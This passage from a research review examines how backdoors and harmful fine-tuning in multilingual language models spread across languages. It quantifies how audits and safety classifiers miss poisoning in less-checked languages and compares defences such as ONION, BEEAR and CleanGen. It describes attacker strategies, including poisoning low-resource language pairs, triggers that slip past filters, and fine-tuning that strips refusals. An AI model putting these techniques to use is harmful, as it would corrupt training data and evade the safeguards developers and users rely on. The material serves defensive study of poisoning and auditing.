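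With two poisoned languages, the smallest change adds about 3.3 points for each sentence and 6.7 for the meaning, because raising *m* raises the score in both languages. A translated trigger in a third language then scores about 1.7 and produces the payload 84% of the time. The numbers are invented and real networks are far more complicated, but the calculation shows that a preference for small changes would be enough to make two languages more effective than one.

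### Harmful behaviour without a trigger

Many behaviours learned in instruction tuning have no special trigger. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) tuned open models with small adapters, tested them in 11 languages on four benchmarks, and described the transfer between tasks and languages as asymmetric. The language of the response can also transfer. After tuning in another language, the models that Hawkins and colleagues tested occasionally answered English prompts in that language.

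This kind of training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-13B-Chat, a model trained mainly on English, 200 harmful questions. It answered none of them in English, 19.5% in Chinese and 19.0% in French. Most, but not all, of its refusals had therefore carried over to Chinese and French.

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on 100 harmful English questions with answers. Afterwards it answered 99.5% of the test questions in English, 98.5% in Chinese and 92.5% in French. In Baichuan 2-13B-Chat, the rate in Chinese rose from 7.0% to 88.0%. Each training example had only one question and answer, but when annotators continued 30 conversations that had begun with a harmful answer, 28 still had harmful responses in the second turn.

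Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, tested this in nine languages. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful pairs in one language at a time, and counted a response as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed it was harmful. Training Qwen2 on the English pairs raised its rate of harmful responses from 0.0% to 50.8% in English, and its mean rate in Italian, Chinese, Bengali and Arabic from 4.6% to 45.3%.

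Loss of ability is unlikely to explain the increase. On a multilingual knowledge test, the same model's score rose slightly in English and Chinese and fell by about three or four points in Italian and Arabic. It fell more in Bengali, from 50.5% to 42.0%.

### Where the change is in the weights

Poppi and colleagues also looked for the weights responsible. For each weight, they calculated

importance = |(weight after tuning − weight before tuning) × gradient|

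where the gradient measures how strongly the weight affects the probability of harmful responses in a given language. They took the 20% of weights with the highest importance in each language and looked for those that appeared in every list.

Some overlap is inevitable, because the change in each weight is the same whichever language supplies the gradient. A better baseline is the overlap with weights important for *harmless* responses. For Qwen2 tuned on English, 45.8% of the top weights were common to all five languages tested, while the overlap with harmless responses was 36.2%. For Llama-3.1, the figures were 97.9% and 49.2%. The evidence that some weights are both specific to harmful behaviour and common to all languages is therefore much stronger for Llama-3.1 than for Qwen2.

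The researchers then copied only the new values of these common weights into the original model. In a further test, they froze the same weights, repeated the harmful training, and copied the common weights from a new set. The table gives Qwen2's rates of harmful responses:

| Test language | Original model (%) | Fully tuned on English (%) | Common weights only (%) | New common weights after freezing (%) |
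|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 50.8 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
| Italian | 6.1 | 50.2 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 48.6 | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| Bengali | 9.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| Arabic | 3.4 | 42.5 | 23.8 | 17.5 |

The two sets of weights do not overlap, because a frozen weight cannot change and so has zero importance. Yet each set produced much of the effect in all five languages. Tuning can therefore store the same behaviour in different places, which complicates the search for a shared mechanism. Disabling the safety neurons that Zhang and colleagues identified weakens refusals in several languages, but another training run could change the same behaviour through other weights.

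Poppi and colleagues also copied the common weights from Llama-3.1 into a version of that model that other developers had adapted to Turkish. This raised the rate of harmful responses in Turkish from 2.9% to 19.4%, even though they had not used Turkish to find the weights.

Harmful tuning seems to spread across languages more easily than the safety training it undoes. Poppi and colleagues cite earlier work in which English refusal training generalised poorly, even to Mandarin Chinese. One reason may be that a model trained to refuse has to recognise that a request is harmful and then refuse it, while a model tuned on harmful answers can comply with everything. A backdoor is also conditional, because the model has to recognise the trigger before acting on it, so evidence that harmful tuning spreads is weak evidence that a backdoor will.

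### Emergent misalignment in several languages

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can also make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests whether the effect crosses languages. The researchers trained Tiny Aya models, which have 3.35 billion parameters, on insecure text in English, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

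The misalignment spread to all seven other languages, but unevenly. It was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction in the network that the researchers associate with misalignment. This is consistent with harmful behaviour spreading through shared representations, but the correlation does not show what caused the spread.

Poor command of a language could also produce uneven results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that measurements of emergent misalignment must separate a change in behaviour from a loss of capability. This matters particularly for Tiny Aya, because versions tuned on English gave confused responses about 44% to 45% of the time in a mixed-language safety test described in Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*. The untuned Tiny Aya Global did so on about 30% of harmful prompts. A test of misalignment in Hausa or Yoruba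 would need to count such responses separately, because they are neither safe refusals nor signs of harmful intent.

### Harmless data with uneven effects

The experiment by Hawkins and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a change in safety can differ between languages. They generated 1,000 harmless English questions and answers, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight languages. They trained six small models on one language at a time, with three runs for each pairing of model and language, and tested the models on 440 harmful requests.

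The table gives the percentage of harmful *English* requests with which three of the models complied:

| Model | Before tuning (%) | Tuned on English (%) | Tuned on Portuguese (%) | Tuned on Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Tuning on Portuguese or Hindi changed the models' behaviour in English, usually by more than tuning on English did. Gemma and Llama became more compliant, while Qwen became less so.

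Tuning could also raise compliance in one language and lower it in another within the same model. After tuning on Hindi, Llama's compliance rose from 34.5% to 50.5% in English but fell from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi. With a weaker training setting, the Hindi rate rose slightly, to 25.3%. In the larger Gemma-3-4B, tuning on Portuguese roughly quadrupled compliance in Portuguese, while tuning on languages other than English generally reduced compliance in English.

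A single default for all languages cannot explain changes in opposite directions. In the simplified model, both *b* and the adjustment for each language would have to change. A larger internal change also does not necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour. In five of the six models, tuning on English shifted the internal difference between harmful and harmless prompts the most, yet it often left compliance closest to its original level.

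Measuring a backdoor whose payload is refusal needs a comparison model fine-tuned on the same data in the same language, but without the poison. Comparing with the model before fine-tuning is not enough, because harmless data can change the refusal rate by tens of percentage points.

### A condition and a behaviour

For a backdoor to transfer, the model must recognise the trigger in the new language and then produce the payload there. Refusals in the language of the prompt require one more step. The chance of success is roughly

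P(recognises the trigger) × P(refuses, given that it does) × P(uses the right language, given that it refuses)

He et al. tested BLOOM with both English refusals and refusals in the prompt's language, again poisoning the Spanish and Indonesian data. An English refusal requires only the first two steps, so dividing the ASR for refusals in the prompt's language by the ASR for English refusals gives a rough estimate of how often the last step succeeds. This is 97% for Chinese, 66% for French, 36% for German and 7% for Japanese. On many German and Japanese prompts, BLOOM apparently recognised the trigger but did not produce a refusal in the right language.

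The estimate is rough because the two attacks used separately trained models, which may not have recognised the trigger equally often. English prompts provide a check because both attacks require an English refusal there. The ASR was 99.8% when the poisoned examples contained English refusals and 88.8% when they contained only Spanish and Indonesian ones. Training on English refusals seems to have helped, even though BLOOM could already write English.

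The failed responses show that a model can refuse a prompt without refusing in the prompt's language. In the published examples, BLOOM produced the same Spanish sentence, "Lo siento, pero no puedo cumplir con tu solicitud" ("I'm sorry, but I can't fulfil your request"), for prompts in Spanish, French and Chinese. This looks like a memorised response. But for an English prompt about whether a Shakespeare quotation came from a comedy or a tragedy, BLOOM produced a Spanish refusal about being unable to determine the grammatical category of a phrase. This refusal was adapted to the question, though badly, and was still in the wrong language.

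GPT-4o combined the steps much more reliably. When asked in Portuguese which elements make up water, the poisoned model replied in Portuguese that it could not help because it was not a chemistry assistant. The test by He and colleagues with responses in 26 languages isolates the steps after recognition, and GPT-4o rarely failed at these.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports the view that late layers choose the language of a response. The researchers could suppress one language and substitute another by changing a small set of features in their models' final layers. A backdoor could therefore lead to a refusal in the earlier layers and still fail when the later layers put that refusal into words.

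### An abstract rule, a broad default or a mixture

The results allow three interpretations of what tuning stores. It may store **an abstract rule**, such as "refuse when the user expresses interest in the topic". BLOOM gives the best evidence for this, because its clean examples rule out a simple change in the model's default behaviour. GPT-4o's response to paraphrases and to triggers in unrelated scripts also supports it. But tuning does not always store an abstract rule. In Lelle's experiments, a small Llama model learned to respond to the letters "per" at the start of a phrase, even when the phrase was meaningless.

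Alternatively, tuning may store a broad default, which clean examples then narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this for harmful behaviour. It shows that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task in its training data, but that misbehaving across tasks is a more stable and efficient solution. Training may therefore tend to produce the general solution when the data fits both.

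*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a similar effect from training examples that contain no bad behaviour. The researchers trained models on responses that were appropriate in one context, then tested them in contexts where the same behaviour was wrong. The models had learned the behaviour but not when it was appropriate. Misaligned responses rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

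A broad default does not explain every case either. Saxena's "duck" model and the second version of *BadLingual* both learned a narrower condition than their training data required.

**A mixture that depends on the model and the data** fits the evidence best. Tuning may strengthen several links to the payload at once: from particular words, from their meaning, from the language and from the default. In *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) make the related proposal that the effects of harmful tuning spread unevenly, depending on the structure of the dataset and the difficulty of the tasks.

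This interpretation can explain almost any result after the fact, but it can't predict transfer without specifying which links a given model will strengthen. Knowing the model isn't enough to specify them. Gemma's transfer fell sharply when Beniwal and colleagues added poisoned examples, although the model, trigger and task were the same.

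## What does an audit of some languages' data miss?

An audit of only the English instruction data can miss a backdoor that affects people who write in English, because training examples in every language change the same parameters. When He and colleagues poisoned BLOOM's Spanish and Indonesian data, the model mentioned a defunct airline in its answers to more than 95% of triggered English prompts, although all 5,000 English training examples were clean.

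### How many examples an auditor must read

Suppose an auditor reads *n* random examples and always recognises a poisoned one. If a share *p* of the examples is poisoned, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one poisoned example is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. The table applies this to a dataset like the one He and colleagues used, with twelve languages of 5,000 examples each and one poisoned language:

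| Where the auditor reads | Readings needed with 1,000 poisoned examples | Readings needed with 250 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned language | 14 (*p* = 20%) | 59 (*p* = 5%) |
| All languages pooled | 179 (*p* = 1.7%) | 718 (*p* = 0.4%) |
| The other eleven languages | No number is enough (*p* = 0) | No number is enough (*p* = 0) |

Reading fourteen examples takes a few minutes, so heavy poisoning is easy to find in an audit of the right language. In the other eleven languages, the formula gives zero for any *n*, so even reading all 55,000 examples would not reveal the poisoning.

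An audit can also miss light poisoning in the data it samples. If 300 random Spanish examples contain no poison, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the poisoning rate is below 1%. But 1% of 5,000 examples is 50, the low end of the range that Wan and colleagues considered in their attack.

Poisoned examples are harder to find in larger datasets. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker needs few, if any, extra poisoned examples as the dataset grows, so the auditor has to read more to find one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned examples, an auditor has to read about 718 random examples from a pool of 60,000, or about 7,200 from a pool of 600,000.

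### Reading an example and recognising it

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises poison on sight. "I HATE YOU!!!" stands out even to someone who cannot read the rest of the example, but a polite refusal is much harder to spot because ordinary instruction data also contains refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues note that human reviewers have trouble spotting poisoned responses written by a language model, such as a fluent answer that mentions a brand.

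If the auditor recognises only a share *r* of the poisoned examples, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. With *r* at 10%, the auditor needs 149 readings instead of 14 in the poisoned language, and about 1,800 instead of 179 in the pooled data.

A topic trigger is even harder to spot because the instruction contains nothing unusual. A single refusal to answer a question about a football match looks like overcaution. The auditor can see the pattern only by comparing examples, because questions about sport are refused while similar questions about music are answered.

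The auditor needs to see a pattern several times to notice it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least three poisoned examples, the auditor must read 30 examples in a language where 20% are poisoned, but 376 in the pooled data. The auditor must also remember the first poisoned example when reaching the third, which is difficult if they are hundreds of examples apart.

Software can make this comparison over the whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 Spanish instructions end with "Me gusta este tema." and all of them get refusals, while 40 of the other 4,000 (1%) do. A program can find that difference without understanding Spanish. It will also flag harmless patterns, such as frequent refusals of requests for medical advice, so a person still has to judge the results. Topics are harder to count than sentences because the program first has to sort the instructions by subject.

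### Where data gets the least checking

Surveys that break down deliberate data tampering by language are hard to find. Audits of ordinary data quality offer indirect evidence, because if a dataset is full of obvious errors, probably few people have read it carefully.

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early audit. Volunteers read a sample of up to 100 lines from each of 205 collections of web text, each in one language or language pair. Fifteen samples had no correct sentences, and less than half of the text was usable in 87 samples.

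Most earlier checks missed these problems because they concentrated on large languages. In mC4, a collection used to train mT5, 72% of the text was correct when all languages were weighted equally, but 93% when they were weighted by size. A random line from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of the eight largest languages, whose text was nearly all correct. A pooled sample can therefore make a dataset look clean even when some of its languages are mostly noise.

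Kreutzer and colleagues also found that, in a subset of one collection, people who did not know a language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. Such checks help find menus, garbled characters and text in the wrong language, but a well-written poisoned response has none of these faults.

More recent audits give a mixed picture:

| Audit | What the auditors checked | Result |
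|---|---|---|
| *GlotCC* (2024) | Whether web text in 653 languages was in the right language | The median score was 100%. |
| *HPLT 3.0* (2025) | An average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages | Few documents were in the wrong language, but the Bosnian data was mostly Serbian. |
| Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* | Samples of 100 from datasets in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and Switzerland | Only 12% of the HPLT 3.0 sample was correct, and 99% of a sample from 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs was unusable. |

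The high score for *GlotCC* is only weak evidence that its data hasn't been tampered with. Native speakers were hard to find, so for languages the auditors didn't know, they relied on clues such as web addresses and country flags. Auditors can identify a text's language this way, but they can't tell whether its content is suspicious.

A large pattern can also get past automatic filters. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, examined 26.5 million Slovak documents from FineWeb2, a web collection that uses one cleaning procedure for about a thousand languages. A language model with tools for searching and counting found that the filters had missed 1.4 million pages from a machine-generated content farm, 5.3% of the total. A native speaker judged 74% of a small sample of these pages to be defective, compared with 8% of random documents.

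The same model also found the farm by reading 300 random documents, which is unsurprising because about 16 of them should have come from the farm. A modest sample in the right language was enough to reveal what the filters had missed. But spam is much easier to recognise than a careful backdoor, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would find one.

These audits all covered web text used for pretraining or translation, and the errors they found were mostly accidental. Instruction datasets are smaller and often get more attention. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) assembled about 503,000 instruction–response pairs in five European languages. For most of the component datasets, two annotators independently graded 50 entries per language. They reviewed every pair in the three safety datasets.

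The audit sample was meant to measure quality, but it could also detect some poisoning. A sample of 50 examples has a 92% chance of including a poisoned one if 5% of the data is poisoned, and a 39% chance if 1% is. The second annotator may help recognize poisoned examples but does not increase the number of examples read.

Baiamonte and colleagues had annotators grade English entries that the team had generated, but not those taken from existing datasets. If an existing English dataset were poisoned, translating it could copy the trigger and payload into four more languages. That would be especially serious for a model like BLOOM, where poisoning a second language greatly increased transfer.

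In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 25 parts of multilingual safety datasets, each in Hausa, Swahili or French. Only six had a published figure for how often annotators agreed in that language. In one project that handled Hausa and Swahili the same way, the translated Hausa policy documents scored 66 for quality, below the project's threshold of 70, while the Swahili ones scored 93. One native speaker had checked 20 pairs in each language. At a 5% poisoning rate, a sample of 20 pairs would contain no poisoned ones more than a third of the time.

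### An attack through a less-checked language pair

Wang and colleagues designed their attack on translation systems around this weakness. They argue that an attacker would choose a language pair that few people can check and use it to try to affect a pair with more users and better-checked data.

One study trained a translation model on 98.8 million sentence pairs in English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil. It put 1,024 poisoned pairs into the Malay–Javanese data and measured the effect on translation from Indonesian to English. Someone checking random pairs from the whole dataset would have to read about 289,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

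The researchers also tried two common filters. One scores whether a sentence is in the language on its label, and the other scores whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each filter removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the data:

| Type of poisoned pair | ASR from Indonesian to English (%) | Left after the language filter (%) | Left after the meaning filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to both sentences | 13.8 | 76.1 | 90.7 |
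| A word replaced in the translation | 13.3 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| Indonesian–English pairs labelled as Malay–Javanese | 19.9 | 50.7 | 100.0 |

A filter that removed data at random would leave 80% of the poisoned pairs. Several results are above 80%, so in those cases the filters kept poisoned pairs at a higher rate than ordinary Malay–Javanese data. This is plausible if the ordinary data is noisy, because well-made poisoned pairs can then look better than real text.

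The most successful attack is only partly an example of cross-lingual transfer, because its poisoned sentences were already in Indonesian and English but filed under the wrong languages. An auditor who opened only the files labelled Indonesian–English would have missed them. The language filter caught about half of them, so checking that each file contains the language on its label is an easy precaution.

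Checking the model's translations would not have helped much. Native speakers rated 50 translations from English into Malay and 50 into Indonesian, from a clean model and from one poisoned by adding words. On a ten-point scale, accuracy fell only from 7.7 to 7.6 for Malay and from 7.4 to 7.1 for Indonesian.

The experiment is a limited guide to instruction tuning because the model was built only for translation. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is not a very low-resource pair in practice. The transfer also depended on shared vocabulary. When they poisoned Tamil–Javanese data with triggers in Tamil script, the attack succeeded about 62% of the time from Tamil to English but never from English to Indonesian.

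### Which languages the filters cover

Developers can screen training data with safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless, but many work best in English. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes most external filters as English-based and cites evidence that one widely used classifier, Prompt-Guard-86M, is less effective on translated prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reviews evidence that models' own safeguards also often weaken outside English.

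Some newer classifiers cover more languages, but they aren't always trained on data in each one. *CREST* (2025) presents a classifier for 100 languages that was trained on translated data in 13 widely used ones. For the other 87, it relies on transfer between languages, the same property that lets a backdoor spread. PolyGuard, a set of 1.91 million training examples for safety classifiers, covers 17 languages, but Onuoha and colleagues point out that Hausa and Swahili are not among them.

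Adding languages to only one class of training data can cause a different failure. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on English missed many more harmful prompts in translation. When only the harmful examples were then translated for training, the classifier began to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The solution was to balance harmful and harmless examples within each language.

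Even a perfect safety classifier would miss backdoors whose output is harmless. It should catch the hate phrase in any language it covers, but it would miss a polite refusal to explain photosynthesis or an answer that mentions an airline. In their survey, Li, Liu and colleagues describe an attack on AI agents in which standard safety tools rated every poisoned example as benign.

Quality filters may do better on these payloads. The same survey reports that one such filter removed most of the poisoned data in a topic-triggered attack. The method depends on poisoned responses being worse than clean ones, and in languages with noisy data they may be only slightly worse, or even better.

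### Dividing the effort between languages

An auditor with limited time has to decide how much to read in each language. The best split depends on whether the attacker is more likely to poison a fixed share of a language's examples or a fixed number of them.

If the attacker poisons a fixed share of a language's data, the auditor should read the same number of examples in every language. Reading 14 examples in each of twelve languages, or 168 in total, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example if 20% of the data in any one language is poisoned. This holds even if some languages have far more data than others.

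If an attacker adds a fixed number of poisoned examples, an auditor has to read more examples in languages with more data. The unequal dataset that He and colleagues used has 25,000 English examples and 5,000 Spanish ones, so 250 poisoned examples would be 5% of the Spanish data but 1% of the English. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor would need to read 59 random examples in Spanish and 299 in English.

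Let *Nₗ* be the number of examples in language *l*, *nₗ* the number the auditor reads and *rₗ* the share of poison the auditor would recognise. With *k* poisoned examples in that language, the chance of missing them all is roughly

exp(−*k* *nₗ* *rₗ* / *Nₗ*)

To keep this chance equal across languages, *nₗ* should be proportional to *Nₗ*/*rₗ*. Allocating readings by size alone would put most of them in English and ignore differences in recognition. If the auditor recognises poison half as often in Thai as in Spanish, Thai needs twice as many readings for the same amount of data. Hiring a fluent Thai reader may be cheaper than doubling the sample. If nobody on the team can recognise poison in Thai, *rₗ* is zero and no sample is large enough.

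Souly and colleagues' findings favour planning for a fixed number of poisoned examples. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum amount of auditing for every language, so that heavy poisoning cannot go unnoticed in a language with little data, and to use this formula to divide the remaining effort.

### Records, translation and tests of the model

Recording who contributed each example can make the search much easier. If one account supplied 1,000 examples and half are poisoned, an auditor who reads five of them at random has a 97% chance of reading at least one poisoned example. The auditor can also compare refusal rates between contributors and check everything a suspicious account submitted in other languages. An attacker can weaken this method by using many accounts.

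The records should cover each dataset's sources as well as the dataset itself. Onuoha and colleagues traced four Swahili datasets partly to the same pool of tweets. A tampered text in such a pool could enter several datasets, and separate audits of those datasets would partly cover the same material.

Official guidance supports record-keeping. The US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and international partners published *AI Data Security* (2025) on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. A summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), lists maliciously modified data and weaknesses in the data supply chain among the guidance's main risks. Another law firm, Willkie (2025), lists digital signatures and tracking data provenance among the recommended practices. The US standards institute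 NIST (2025) also includes data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

A digital signature can reveal that someone changed a file after its owner signed it, but not that a contributor had already put poisoned examples in it. In the attack that He and colleagues describe, every signature could be valid, so signatures complement an audit but do not replace it.

Translating all the data into English before screening lets developers use the stronger English tools. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites evidence that translating text into English and then checking it for toxicity works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Translation also lets a program match triggers that have the same meaning in different languages. The Spanish "Me gusta este tema." and the Indonesian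 "Aku suka topik ini." share almost no words, but both become "I like this topic.", so a program can count them as one repeated sentence.

Translation can also hide evidence. Lemofouet and colleagues report that some harmful content changes its meaning in translation. A translator may also drop a meaningless trigger string such as "cf". When the trigger is the language of the text, as in *BadLingual*, translation removes it. Auditors should therefore screen both the original text and the translation.

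Finally, developers can test the trained model in languages they didn't audit. Ordinary questions will rarely reveal a backdoor, so the test is most useful after an audit has found a suspicious phrase. Developers can then translate the phrase into every supported language and compare responses with and without it. If the backdoor works half the time in some language, five triggered prompts have a 97% chance of activating it at least once. If a model misbehaves in English but its English data is clean, developers can also search its data in other languages, which may contain the cause.

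Scoring these tests requires people who know the languages. Onuoha and colleagues describe a joint exercise in which national AI safety institutes tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An automated judge disagreed with human judges most in Swahili, Telugu and Hindi.

### When a local audit protects more

The case for auditing every language is weaker if backdoors rarely spread in the model being trained. Suppose an attacker poisons one of twelve languages at random, and the backdoor always works in that language. It also works in each other language at a transfer rate *t*. The average attack success rate in English is then (100% + 11*t*)/12. If an audit finds and removes any poison in the English data, 11*t*/12 remains. The table uses three transfer rates from models poisoned in one language:

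| Transfer rate | Average ASR in English before the audit (%) | After the audit (%) | Risk removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2%, as in Aya | 9.4 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 7.5%, as in BLOOM with the hate phrase | 15.2 | 6.9 | 55 |
| 66.4%, as in Gemma | 69.2 | 60.9 | 12 |

Auditing the English data removes most of the risk to English users in a model like Aya, but very little in one like Gemma. A developer who serves only English speakers and has good evidence of low transfer could reasonably devote most of the audit to English, though speakers of other languages would remain exposed to poisoned data in their own languages.

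The transfer rate is hard to know in advance because in both Gemma and Aya it changed with the trigger and the amount of poisoned data. A developer can measure transfer by planting a harmless test backdoor in a separate copy of the model, but an attacker may use a different trigger, payload or number of poisoned examples.

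## Which defences work in every language?

Only one of the four defences that He and colleagues tried on BLOOM stopped the backdoor in nearly every test in all twelve languages. That defence needs a second model trusted to be free of backdoors. The other three lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in some languages and barely changed it in others. Newer methods can find or remove certain backdoors without knowing the trigger, but their developers tested them mostly on English prompts.

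### Four defences on a poisoned BLOOM

He et al. tested four defences on BLOOM with poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data. Each acts on the prompt, the trained model or its responses, so a developer can use them without inspecting the training data.

ONION deletes words that look out of place before the prompt reaches the model. A separate language model, in this case mGPT, measures the prompt's perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict. The suspicion score for word *i* is

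*f*ᵢ = perplexity of the whole prompt − perplexity without word *i*

ONION removes any word whose deletion makes the prompt much easier to predict. This works better against a stray trigger string such as "cf" than against a trigger sentence whose words fit together, such as "I like this topic."

Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on untampered examples to try to remove the backdoor. He et al. used 500 new examples in each of the twelve languages and made two passes over them.

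BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first searches for a shift in a middle layer's hidden states that produces the unwanted behaviour, as a trigger might. The second trains the model to respond normally despite that shift. The defender needs some idea of the unwanted behaviour but does not need to know the trigger.

CleanGen checks the response while the model is writing it. For each token, it compares the probabilities from the suspect model and from a clean reference model:

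*s* = P(token | suspect model) / P(token | reference model)

He and colleagues set the limit at 20. When the ratio is higher, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice.

The table gives the ASR for the hate phrase. It leaves out German, Japanese, Korean and Thai, where the rate was at most 8% without any defence.

| Test language | No defence (%) | ONION (%) | Clean fine-tuning (%) | BEEAR (%) | CleanGen (%) |
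|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Vietnamese | 99.8 | 99.7 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| French | 98.7 | 51.3 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Portuguese | 96.3 | 96.3 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 0.0 |
| English | 95.0 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 92.3 | not reported | 58.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Russian | 46.8 | 46.8 | 37.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
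| **Mean of all twelve** | **61.6** | **51.9 (eleven)** | **53.9** | **54.7** | **0.0** |

### What the averages hide

The three weaker defences look about equally useful on average, but they helped in different languages. ONION nearly halved the rate in French and did nothing in Portuguese. Clean fine-tuning helped most in Chinese, and BEEAR in Russian. None of the three had any effect on the hate phrase in Spanish or Indonesian, the languages the attacker had poisoned.

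ONION's average also makes the filter look more effective than it was, because it omits Chinese. Over the same eleven languages, the mean without a defence was 58.8%, so ONION lowered it by about 7 points rather than 10.

He and colleagues do not explain why ONION works better in some languages. mGPT may be more accurate in some languages, or deleting one word may disable some translated triggers more easily than others. The gap was even larger for the brand name, where the rate fell from 99.8% to 36.0% in English but only from 99.2% to 86.8% in Vietnamese.

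In Portuguese and Russian, the rates for the hate phrase and for refusals in the prompt's language are the same to a tenth of a point with and without the ONION filter, but the brand name's rate in Portuguese fell by 17 points. If each attack used the same test prompts, the filter must have changed some of them, which makes such exact matches unlikely. Small differences between languages in the ONION results therefore deserve little weight.

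Clean fine-tuning has a weak effect because only examples that pair the trigger with a normal response contradict the backdoor, and the developer would have to know the trigger to write them.

BEEAR may have made BLOOM less useful in Russian. It cut English refusals to Russian prompts from 82.3% to 1.8%, but the results do not show how well the model still answered ordinary Russian questions. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used BEEAR on a Llama-3.1-8B model with a random string as the trigger. The ASR fell from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, so a low ASR can mean that the defence has damaged the model.

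On GPT-4o, He and colleagues could test only ONION, because the other three defences need access to the model's weights. With ONION applied, the mean ASR was still 89.3% when the poisoned language was French and 82.9% when it was Chinese. Protection again varied widely between languages.

### CleanGen's second model

CleanGen works across languages because it compares the probabilities that the poisoned model and a clean model give to each output word, and does not look for the trigger. If the poisoned model gives the first word of "I HATE YOU!!!" a probability of 0.99 and the clean model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 990, which is far above CleanGen's limit whatever the language of the prompt.

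The brand name also fell to 0.0% everywhere. Refusals were slightly harder to stop, with up to 10.3% remaining in English. Some of these may have been ordinary refusals.

He and colleagues trained a second BLOOM on an untampered version of the dataset to serve as the reference. They point out that a developer who already had such a model would have little reason to use the suspect one. A smaller trusted model might still be useful as a reference, but it would have to work well in every language the main model serves. If its Thai were poor, it would give low probabilities to good Thai words, and CleanGen would replace them with worse ones.

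The reference model can also introduce its own backdoor. He and colleagues gave it one with the same trigger sentence but English refusals as the payload. The hate phrase disappeared from the combined system's responses, but the mean ASR for refusals across twelve languages was 60.8%. When the reference model's trigger was a topic instead, prompts on that topic led to refusals 55.3% of the time.

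A more likely danger is that both models have the same backdoor, for example because their developers used the same tampered public dataset. He et al. did not test this, but by the formula, if the two models gave the payload token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, the ratio would be 1.1 and CleanGen would let the token through. If the backdoor transfers between languages in both models, this could happen even if the developers used versions of the dataset in different languages.

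### Translating every prompt

Zheng and colleagues used a particular sequence of languages as the trigger. They found that translating the input was an effective defence, but ONION and further training were not. ONION also did little against the single-language triggers in *BadLingual*. But in their 2026 survey, Li, Liu and colleagues consider translation impractical against such triggers because it loses meaning specific to the original language, and they describe defence against them as an open problem.

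Translation is a poor defence against a trigger that works through its meaning, and could make matters worse. BLOOM produced the hate phrase on most triggered English prompts but not on German ones, so translating German prompts into English before giving them to the model would probably expose German users to a backdoor that had not affected them.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Another approach is to recover the trigger from the finished model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and has four steps:

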